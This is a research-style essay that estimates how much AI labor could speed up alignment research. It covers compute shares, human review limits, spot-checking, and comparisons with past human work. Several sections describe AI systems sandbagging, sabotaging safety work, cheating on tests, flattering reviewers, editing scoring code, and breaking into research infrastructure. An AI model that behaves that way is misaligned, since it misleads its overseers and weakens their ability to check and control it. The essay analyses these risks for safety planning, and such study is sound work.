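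Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down gives 66% of its computing power to capabilities and 4% to other research. In their example with a slowdown, capabilities drop to 20%, but the share that serves customers rises from about 20% to 51%, taking roughly two thirds of the freed computing power. The figures are invented, but they show that limiting capabilities research doesn't by itself move much AI labor to safety. To do that, an agreement would have to set a minimum for safety as well as a maximum for capabilities.

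They think stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the audits could confirm a drop from 66% to 20%, but not whether a company uses 4% for safety research or none.

Other proposals would reveal less about the split. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how many researchers work on each team. This would show how companies divide human labor, but it would become less informative as AI systems take over the work. Their metric for computing power sorts it by activity, such as training, evaluation and internal use of models, but each activity can serve safety or other purposes. Because they consider this information commercially sensitive, they recommend that companies report it confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry totals. Cotra prefers publication because outside experts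 could then examine the figures and raise the alarm. She adds that there are so few companies that people could probably guess each one's numbers from an industry total anyway.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power among three things the company wants the public to be able to track. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures. They could check how Anthropic classifies its research, but might not be free to publish what they find. When METR assessed the company's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so. Under similar terms, the public might learn that outsiders had confirmed a safety share of 12% without learning which projects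 Anthropic had counted as safety.

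## How much of the gain would be lost to checking, distrust and delay?

AI labor assigned to safety becomes useful research only after people have checked the results, decided to rely on them and put them to use. These steps take human time, which doesn't grow with the number of chips. In one optimistic scenario, Greenblatt assumes that delays and similar losses halve the benefit.

### The ceiling on human hours

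Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and a typical project takes them 1,000 hours (all invented numbers). They finish 2,000 projects a year. AI researchers then take over most of the work, but people still spend 100 hours on each project to choose the question, read the results and decide what to do next. The same staff can now finish 20,000 projects a year. They can't go beyond this 10x speedup, because

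highest speedup = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do at human speed

and that share is 10%. Extra AI researchers help only until people run out of hours:

| Human hours per project | Highest speedup | Researcher-equivalents needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2x | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10x | 9,000 |
| 10 | 100x | 99,000 |
| 1 | 1,000x | 999,000 |

A million AI researchers would all have work only if people spent about an hour on each project, which is barely enough time to read the results. The table counts finished projects, so the parallelization penalty would reduce progress further. If a full review shows that half the projects are useless, people spend 200 hours on each useful one, and the ceiling drops from 10x to 5x.

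Nobody has published the human share for safety research, but OpenAI has measured how often its researchers have to help their agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

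A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that the agents' success rate without help on tasks of this length rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Across tasks of all lengths, agents succeeded alone 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

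The time saved depends heavily on how long a person takes to deal with failed attempts. Suppose AI agents succeed at 35% of tasks that would take a person six hours, and a person needs half an hour to check each attempt. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, the average human time is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours per task, a speedup of only 1.4x. If an hour of help can rescue a failed attempt, the average falls to 1.15 hours and the speedup is about 5x. These averages are per task, so running more agents doesn't change them.

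A survey in the November report gives a rough idea of how much of the gain remains after all this checking. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's labor by about 1.7. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agents per calendar day. The survey answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that an agent's workday is worth much less than a researcher's.

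### When AI systems review each other

The possible gain is larger if AI systems also do the reviewing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI progress can become extremely fast only if AI systems do most of the management, approval and review. She would like companies to publish the fraction of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, because it indicates how capable the systems are and how much people defer to them.

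People could keep some oversight without delaying the research. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which automated research goes ahead while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. AI systems could also break a difficult evaluation into smaller ones, or learn to imitate the verdicts of a slow and expensive review process.

In the example above, suppose AI systems review every project and people recheck one in ten, spending 100 hours on each. The average falls to 10 human hours per project, which raises the ceiling to 100x, or 200,000 projects a year. If the AI reviewers miss a serious flaw in one project in a thousand, 200 flawed projects get past them each year. People would find about 20 of these, even if they caught every flaw in the projects they rechecked. Those 20 would still show roughly how many others there are and what the AI reviewers tend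 to miss. Spot checks work well when each error does limited damage, but they are a poor safeguard when one missed flaw could make people lose control of the next system.

AI review also fails when the reviewers make the same mistakes as the researchers, which is likely if both are copies of one model. And it may not help people judge work far beyond their own understanding. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Human physicists might have as much trouble with superhuman string theory. But he thinks that, with AI help, research at the level of top human experts is substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman research, and the first AI systems to do safety research only need to reach that level.

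### Plausible but wrong

An AI system with no hidden aims can still produce research that nobody should rely on. According to Carlsmith, it might cheat on the test that measures its success, or tell reviewers what they want to hear.

People reviewing a human colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research. They may not have such evidence about an AI system, so they have to judge the work on its own, and Carlsmith expects this to make adequate review harder. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained to the company about "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

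Undetected errors do more damage when later work combines many results. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 results, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch 15 of the wrong ones and also reject 10 good ones by mistake. Of the 75 results they accept, 5 (about 7%) are wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for a list of ideas to try. But if an argument that a new system is safe depends on ten of these results, the chance that all ten are right is only about 50%. People can reduce the danger by rechecking the ten results before they rely on the argument, but this takes more human hours.

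### Poor work on purpose

A scheming system could withhold effort, giving people less research than it was capable of, perhaps without their knowing. It could also sabotage its research, which can leave people worse off than having no research, because they may build the next system on a false result. Carlsmith expects undetected sabotage to be more harmful than ordinary mistakes because the system chooses its errors to undermine safety.

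Scheming also undermines the plan to test systems on problems people can check before trusting them on harder ones, because a schemer could behave well in the tests. People could then use only the results they could check thoroughly. Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting safe experimental work from scheming systems than safe conceptual work. If he is right, scheming would remove most of what AI could contribute to conceptual problems, which may be little anyway, and some of what it could contribute to experiments.

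He finds the idea of using schemers for alignment research frightening and would look for another plan first. If people do it at all, he thinks they should stop as soon as they have enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. In the 2025 essay, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also found it plausible that the first systems able to automate research wouldn't be schemers, especially if they arrived soon and resembled those models. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 don't prove that judgment wrong, because an agent can break into a computer to pass a test without any long-term aim.

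The same distrust applies to other protective work. Cotra disagreed when the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that AI would be easier to use for problems other than alignment. A misaligned system that might later want to threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do poor work on biodefense now. It would also have a reason to undermine tools that help people think more clearly, because they might then notice that it was misaligned.

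Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if people check everything all the time, their checking limits how fast the research can go, but if they don't, they may hand the AI systems the power to take over. She thinks a crucial step is finding an arrangement that makes people comfortable relying on the systems' output. Until then, people can at least focus their checking where a mistake would do the most harm, such as on assessments of the next model.

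OpenAI has already had to restrict models it did not trust enough. On July 20, 2026, it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted to the tighter rules. On August 7, it added restrictions for GPT-6 Astra alone, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by another 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

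These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2% that week. Almost none of the computing power went unused, but more of it went to models other than the company's best. A safety team in crunch time could similarly have plenty of AI labor from older models it trusts and little from the newest ones. That shortage would hurt most on problems that only the newest models can solve.

### How long organizations take

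Even good research tools add nothing until people use them. The 80,000 Hours interviewer worried that AI companies might debate moving resources to safety for so long that little of a short window would be left by the time they decided.

Cotra sees a similar risk at funders. If a grant at Open Philanthropy needed four layers of approval and each took two weeks (an invented figure), approval would take up 15% of a 12-month window or 31% of a six-month one. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that such delays would matter less if AI had already automated much of the funder's own work. Her organization's AI team might then have the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45, and the staff would know from experience how useful AI labor was.

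She is more concerned that AI will become excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining poor at making grants. The funder would then have good reason to spend heavily on AI labor in those fields, but its staff would not know from their own experience that the time had come, and they would still be working at their old speed.

OpenAI says its documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, through hiring and transfers, and grew faster after the July incident. At the average rate for the whole period, doubling that effort takes nearly ten months. A company can reassign AI agents much faster, but unless it can also find people to direct them, it soon reaches the limit on human hours.

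Some organizations may also remain behind. Suppose a safety group always uses AI systems three months older than the best ones, and AI labor grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. The group would then have less than half the AI labor it would have with the newest systems. If the pace of research is proportional to labor raised to the power 0.3, the group's research would go about 21% slower. With a six-month lag, the group would have a fifth of the labor, and its research would go about 38% slower.

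### Preparing in advance

Much of the preparation is dull, task-specific work. Carlsmith's examples include building the software that lets a model act, designing interfaces for its users, and fixing problems with its training. He says people simply have to put in the effort. A shortage of good examples of alignment research may be harder to fix, because the field is young and has few experts who can give feedback on an AI system's work.

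The interpretability researchers who found that AI agents misunderstood their specialist software have proposed several remedies. One is to put all of a package's code and documentation into a single file that an agent can read. Another is to have agents write their own guides. One agent tries a series of tasks and records what it misunderstood, then a new agent attempts similar tasks with only the guide to help it.

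Shared test environments could save more time. People set up the code for training and scoring once, and agents then change only the part they are studying. The researchers think spending a day on this could easily be worthwhile, because agents could use the same setup to test any number of variations. Reviewers would also have less to check if the environment prevented agents from changing the scoring code. The researchers found that agents sometimes edited this code without being told to. An agent may make such an edit only to fix an error, but the edit can make the scores too high or too low.

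A team can also write detailed plans now and leave the engineering to better agents later. In the group's example, a team completes ten small projects in six months and then uses AI to finish a large one in two more. If it had started with the large project, it would have finished that project in seven months instead of eight, but without completing the ten small ones. Waiting is a bad choice if other research depends on the large project, or if the better agents arrive late.

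Such tools might also speed up capabilities research, but the group expects a much smaller benefit there because agents already handle popular software packages fairly well. This argument is convincing for guides to specialist software, but less so for test environments, which capabilities researchers could use just as easily.

### Which losses shrink as models improve?

AI systems should make fewer honest mistakes, so people should need less time to check and correct each task. OpenAI's rising success rates are consistent with this. Agents are also taking over some of the technical support that slows new projects down. According to OpenAI, attendance has declined at the office hours several of its teams held for researchers whose experiments weren't working, and one team has stopped holding them.

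But the human share may not fall to zero. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing part of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Checking could also slow down again once AI researchers are better than the people who review their work, unless AI reviewers improve at the same pace.

Distrust could grow as models improve. A more capable scheming model would be better at hiding poor work, and people would lose more by trusting it. Better interpretability research could reverse this, but if AI systems do much of the research, people must first be able to trust it.

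Even if delays get shorter as AI speeds up safety research, they may lose more progress. An eight-week delay at a 2x speedup loses 16 weeks of progress at the normal pace, while a four-week delay at a 20x speedup loses 80 weeks.

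## What total do the estimates give, and how does it compare with earlier human work?

Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, says the key question for solving alignment is whether people can safely automate alignment research. The other question is whether they can then do enough of it. Greenblatt is one of the few people to answer the second question with a number. He estimates a total of about six additional effective years.

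### Greenblatt's six years

The figure comes from *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025). A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system is safe enough to use. Greenblatt wanted cases showing that the chance of an existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime was below 0.25%. He thought a leading company would have less than a 20% chance of producing such cases if it built AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within four years. He estimated the figure to test the hope that earlier AI systwould speed up safety and security work enough to fit many more years' worth into those four.

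He supposed, "quite optimistically", that people might get a year with AI systems that triple the rate of research labor and a year with systems that multiply it by ten, or 3 + 10 = 13 effective years in total. He then halved the benefit to account for integration delays, the costs of safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. Half of 13 is 6.5. But people would have made two years of progress anyway, so the gain is 11 years, and half of that is 5.5. Both results are close to his estimate of six. He credits five of those years to the 10x systems, which fits either calculation, since half of 10 is 5 and half of 9 is 4.5.

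The total depends heavily on the 10x systems. Greenblatt expected them to arrive less than a year before AI that outperforms top experts, so assuming a full year is generous. If that period lasts only three months, the gain falls from 5.5 years to 2.1. People would also have to be confident that the 10x systems weren't sabotaging the safety work, and without these systems the gain is only one year. Greenblatt noted that a safety case for them could be harder to make than one for their successors, because people would have had little AI help by then.

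His 3x and 10x are also increases in labor, and progress may speed up much less. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in the speed of labor doubles the pace of progress. At that rate, the two years would yield 1.4 + 2 = 3.4 effective years, a gain of 1.4 years, or 0.7 after halving. The 0.7 is probably too low, because Greenblatt's halving already covers some of the difficulty of speeding up safety research. Still, treating the six years as six years of progress assumes that chips for experiments hardly matter.

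Greenblatt thought even ten effective years, the original four plus six more, seemed too few. The company would need security to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It would also have to rule out scheming, and he thought that even after very favorable evidence he might still put the chance of scheming at 3%, twelve times his limit for all risks combined.

His estimate of six years applies only to the period before AI can replace nearly all human researchers, which is roughly when Cotra's window begins. He thought very high acceleration might be possible after that, so forecasts that continue to superintelligence can give far larger totals without contradicting him.

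### A formula with all the factors

A more general calculation needs the window, the labor, an exponent for diminishing returns, and the losses:

speedup = ((human labor + AI safety labor) ÷ human labor)^exponent

effective years gained = window × (speedup − 1) × (1 − losses)

The losses reduce only the gain, assuming human research continues at its usual rate. With 1,000 human researchers and an exponent of 0.5, adding 100 researcher-equivalents gives a speedup of 1.05x, and adding 10,000 gives 3.3x. With an exponent of 0.8, adding 10,000 would give 6.8x.

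The cases below illustrate the range and are not forecasts. The six-month and one-year windows are Cotra's minimum and default, and the two-year window is Greenblatt's. For labor, the low case uses Cotra's example of 100 researcher-equivalents on safety. The other cases apply Anthropic's reported 12% safety share to Cotra's figure of 100,000 and Greenblatt's figure of 1 million. The exponents for empirical research come from the interviews with AI researchers (0.10 and 0.44) and from Cotra (0.30). For losses, the middle value of one half is Greenblatt's, and the 75% and 25% are guesses.

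Nobody has published an exponent or a loss rate for conceptual research, so the table's figures for both are guesses. The table halves the empirical exponents because more of the steps may have to happen in sequence. It also assumes larger losses because Carlsmith expects people to have more trouble evaluating this work.

| Case | Window | AI labor per 1,000 human researchers | Exponent | Losses | Speedup before losses | Effective years gained |
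|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empirical** | | | | | | |
| Low | 6 months | 100 | 0.10 | 75% | 1.01x | almost none |
| Middle | 1 year | 12,000 | 0.30 | 50% | 2.2x | 0.6 |
| High | 2 years | 120,000 | 0.44 | 25% | 8.2x | 10.9 |
| **Conceptual** | | | | | | |
| Low | 6 months | 100 | 0.05 | 90% | 1.00x | almost none |
| Middle | 1 year | 12,000 | 0.15 | 75% | 1.5x | 0.1 |
| High | 2 years | 120,000 | 0.22 | 50% | 2.9x | 1.9 |

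In the middle case, a year of AI labor adds about seven months of empirical progress and six weeks of conceptual progress. In the low case, it adds less than a day of empirical progress. The low and high cases are extreme because each requires every input to be off in the same direction.

The formula leaves out several things that would raise the total. AI labor would grow during the window. Some of that labor would come from faster thinking instead of more copies, which avoids the parallelization penalty. Later systems might also have ideas that no number of human-level researchers would have. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast includes such improvements and implies as many as 118 effective years if people keep control up to superintelligence. The middle case better describes a year with systems at roughly human level.

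The number of effective years also depends on the baseline. In the earlier example of a single company, 12,000 researcher-equivalents on safety gave about 8 effective years, mostly because the company had only 50 human safety researchers. An effective year in that example meant a year's progress by 50 people, rather than by 1,000 as it does here.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle empirical case and changes one input at a time.

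| Input | Range | Effective years gained | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of 100,000 researcher-equivalents | 0.1% to 12% | 0.01 to 0.58 | 40 |
| Exponent | 0.10 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 1.05 | 7 |
| Length of the window | 6 months to 2 years | 0.29 to 1.16 | 4 |
| Losses | 75% to 25% | 0.29 to 0.87 | 3 |
| Total AI labor, at a 12% share | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.58 to 1.61 | 3 |

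The safety share has by far the largest effect, and most of that effect comes from the low end of its range. A hundred researcher-equivalents add little to a field of 1,000 people. The gain grows almost in proportion to AI labor while AI labor is small compared with human labor, and strong diminishing returns begin only once AI labor exceeds human labor. The total number of AI researchers, which forecasters have studied in the most detail, therefore matters less than whether a company assigns more than a token share of them to safety.

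The exponent matters more as labor grows. With 120,000 researcher-equivalents, raising it from 0.10 to 0.44 multiplies the gain by 12, compared with 7 when there is less labor. People could also learn more about the exponent in advance than about any other input, by measuring how much faster safety teams work when they get more agents.

### How many people work on safety now?

The formula's figure of 1,000 human researchers is a round number. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that 67 active organizations employed the equivalent of 604 full-time technical safety researchers, and that about 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. For each organization, he looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess.

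McAleese's count is probably low. One commenter noticed that his revisions kept raising the figures for earlier years, and inferred that including the people he was still missing would raise the total by 50 to 100%. Another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, while McAleese had listed 30. The count also excludes staff who work on safety only some of the time.

Published papers also suggest an undercount. One group had an AI model classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model labeled 999 papers from 2026 as safety research, up from 101 in 2023, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. The group retrieved the text of 954 of these and confirmed a link to a known safety organization or funder for only 150. Much of the field's growth seems to come from people whom a list of safety organizations would miss.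 However, the model used a broad definition of safety and judged each paper by its title and abstract.

McAleese found that the number of technical researchers grew 21% a year. At that rate, his 604 would have become about 730 by September 2026, or 1,100 to 1,460 after correcting for the suspected undercount. The true growth rate may be higher, because he assumed that each organization had always had its present number of staff, which overstates the early counts and understates growth. A commenter cited figures suggesting that capabilities research grows by 30 to 40% a year. If so, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers falls by about a tenth every year.

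### Twenty-five years of human work

If a field grows 21% a year, all its past labor equals about five years of work at its present size. For 1,000 researchers, that is roughly 5,200 researcher-years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (March 2026) uses a broader definition and estimates 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a central value of about 10,000. Its figures are rough estimates from ChatGPT and Claude, many based on McAleese's data. ChatGPT's answers tended to be higher, and the post's author could not find out why.

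In the middle case, AI systems could supply 12,000 researcher-years in one year. That is more than twice the lower of these totals for human work and slightly more than the post's central value.

The comparison is very different for progress than for labor. Suppose the exponent of 0.30 also applied when the field was smaller, so that a tenth as many researchers as today made progress half as fast. The 25 years since 2001 would then amount to about 13 effective years at the present rate. The middle case adds 0.6 effective years, or about 4% of that, even though it uses at least as much labor as the whole history of the field. People did the earlier work over 25 years and could build on one another's results, while the AI labor arrives within one year. The high case adds nearly 11 effective years, which is close to the field's total progress so far.

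The same post estimates that the safety work on steam engines took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. It also offers a guess that alignment is 10 to 20% done. Since the field has done about 10,000 person-years of work so far, it would need another 40,000 to 90,000. The middle case would supply less than a third of that, and the high case, at 240,000 researcher-years, would supply more than enough. But the 10 to 20% guess is based on one person's review of the field, and many researchers would reject it, especially those who think alignment needs an idea nobody has had yet. The post also suggests that AI systems might contribute millions of person-years in a few years, though people would still have to do a great deal of planning and checking.

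### How much can people do before the window?

How much work people get done before the window opens depends on when it opens. The AI Futures forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, about a year away. Greenblatt gave later dates in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, with about a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate an AI company's work within four years and about 50% within eight.

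If the field starts with 1,000 researchers, grows 21% a year and has an exponent of 0.30, people would contribute:

| Time until the window opens | Researcher-years | Effective years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,100 | 1.0 |
| 4 years | 6,000 | 4.5 |
| 8 years | 18,900 | 10.1 |

Even one more year of human work would therefore add more empirical progress than AI systems do in the middle case. In four years, people would add about three quarters as much as in Greenblatt's six years. AI labor clearly outweighs the human work that could still come before it only in something like the high case.

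Faster growth of the field would help modestly. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* proposes more than doubling the growth rate. Doubling it from 21% to 42% a year would raise human labor over four years from 6,000 to 8,700 researcher-years, and progress from 4.5 to 5.0 effective years. That half year is nearly as much as AI systems add in the middle case. If the window is only a year away, recruiting would add very little before it opens, although the new researchers could still help direct AI labor during it.

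### Does 90% of the work come at the end?

One safety researcher has claimed that 90% of the "actual" work will happen in early crunch time, which is much shorter than the window. Early crunch time starts when a company has trained its first model that could cause a catastrophe if the company were careless, and ends when the company begins to use the model internally. Until such a model exists, researchers can experiment only on weak substitutes for it.

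The researcher expects people's time to be extremely scarce in that period. Each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue, and it might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today. Months of preparation now would be worthwhile if they saved days or even hours then. Today's experiments could show which of two techniques to try first, even if their exact results meant little. They would also produce reusable software and show who is good at which kind of work.

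Quantity alone can't explain the 90%. In the middle case, the full one-year window gives 1.6 effective years of research, one from people and 0.6 from AI. That is 11% of the total when added to the field's previous 13 effective years. A year of work on the real model would have to be worth about 76 years of work on substitutes for the share to reach 90%. If a day of work in that window is worth a month now, the ratio is about 30 to 1 and the share is 78%. One person who replied thought that particularly good research today is worth as much as research in crunch time, which leaves the share at 11%. So the dispute is mainly about how well results from today's models carry over to dangerous ones.

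In another reply, a critic questioned whether preparation helps, arguing that people who run many weak experiments may enter crunch time with confident but wrong ideas and miss a fatal problem that they would have noticed with no ideas. The researcher who made the claim conceded that this is a problem, especially for junior researchers, who tend to take exact results too seriously. The critic thought that experienced researchers make the same mistake and that people should often ignore such results completely.

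There may also be no clear crunch time. A company might keep replacing parts of a system made of several models and tools, and nobody might notice until well afterwards when the whole system became dangerous. Researchers who had saved their effort for crunch time could then miss it.

### Adding or multiplying

The formula above adds human and AI labor together. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative one, in which people mostly supervise AI researchers. The limit in the multiplicative model is how well people can direct the research and judge its results, so people who understand more get more out of the same AI labor.

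Suppose people do 10 effective years of research before the window and AI systems then contribute another 30 (both numbers are invented). In the additive model, AI systems contribute 30 years no matter how much people did earlier. In the multiplicative model, they contribute three years for every earlier year of human work. The table shows what an eleventh year of human work is worth, first with this AI contribution and then with one ten times as large.

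| | Additive total | Multiplicative total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 human years | 40 | 40 |
| 11 human years | 41 | 44 |
| 10 human years, ten times the AI contribution | 310 | 310 |
| 11 human years, ten times the AI contribution | 311 | 341 |

In the additive model, the extra year of early human work falls from 2.5% to 0.3% of the total as AI labor increases. In the multiplicative model, the extra year always raises the total by 10%, so it adds more when there is more AI labor. Gietelink Oldenziel concludes that if the multiplicative model is right, people should start now on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

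One respondent accepted that supervision may be a bottleneck. For someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem, however, the respondent favored working on general methods for overseeing AI systems over studying the problem to become a better supervisor. On this view, better oversight would let people use more powerful systems at the same level of risk and would help with everyone's problems at once. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can measure the level of risk scientifically, so "the same level" has no clear meaning without more basic research. The answer was that a safety team can still judge whether it is equally worried about two plans. That judgment seems enough for choosing between the plans, but not for deciding whether either is safe.

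Anthropic's August experiment on ten model faults gives some support to both models. Human proposals didn't improve the agents' results, but the several good tests that humans built multiplied what the agents could achieve.

An interpretability researcher has described a similar division in his own field. AI systems might soon do much of his experimental work, so he wondered whether he should instead spend his time now working out what counts as a good explanation of a model's behavior. AI systems could then safely search for explanations that fit the definition. He had doubts about this plan because people rarely find good definitions without doing some experiments, and because he didn't much trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate first.

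In the combined formula, this kind of preparation would mostly reduce the losses. Cutting them from 50% to 25% in the middle empirical case raises the gain from 0.58 to 0.87 effective years. Getting the same improvement from labor alone would take about 28,000 researcher-equivalents instead of 12,000.

How long people's understanding keeps multiplying AI output depends on how soon AI systems can direct research themselves. In the moderate version of Africa's forecast, agents can work alone for four to five days by April 2027, and by mid-2027 people can hand over open-ended experimental work but not a full cycle of research. In the aggressive version, agents can work alone for 15 to 18 days by April, and by mid-2027 researchers manage mostly or entirely AI systems. People still direct the research in both versions, so the multiplicative model would apply at least to the start of a window that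 opened in 2027.
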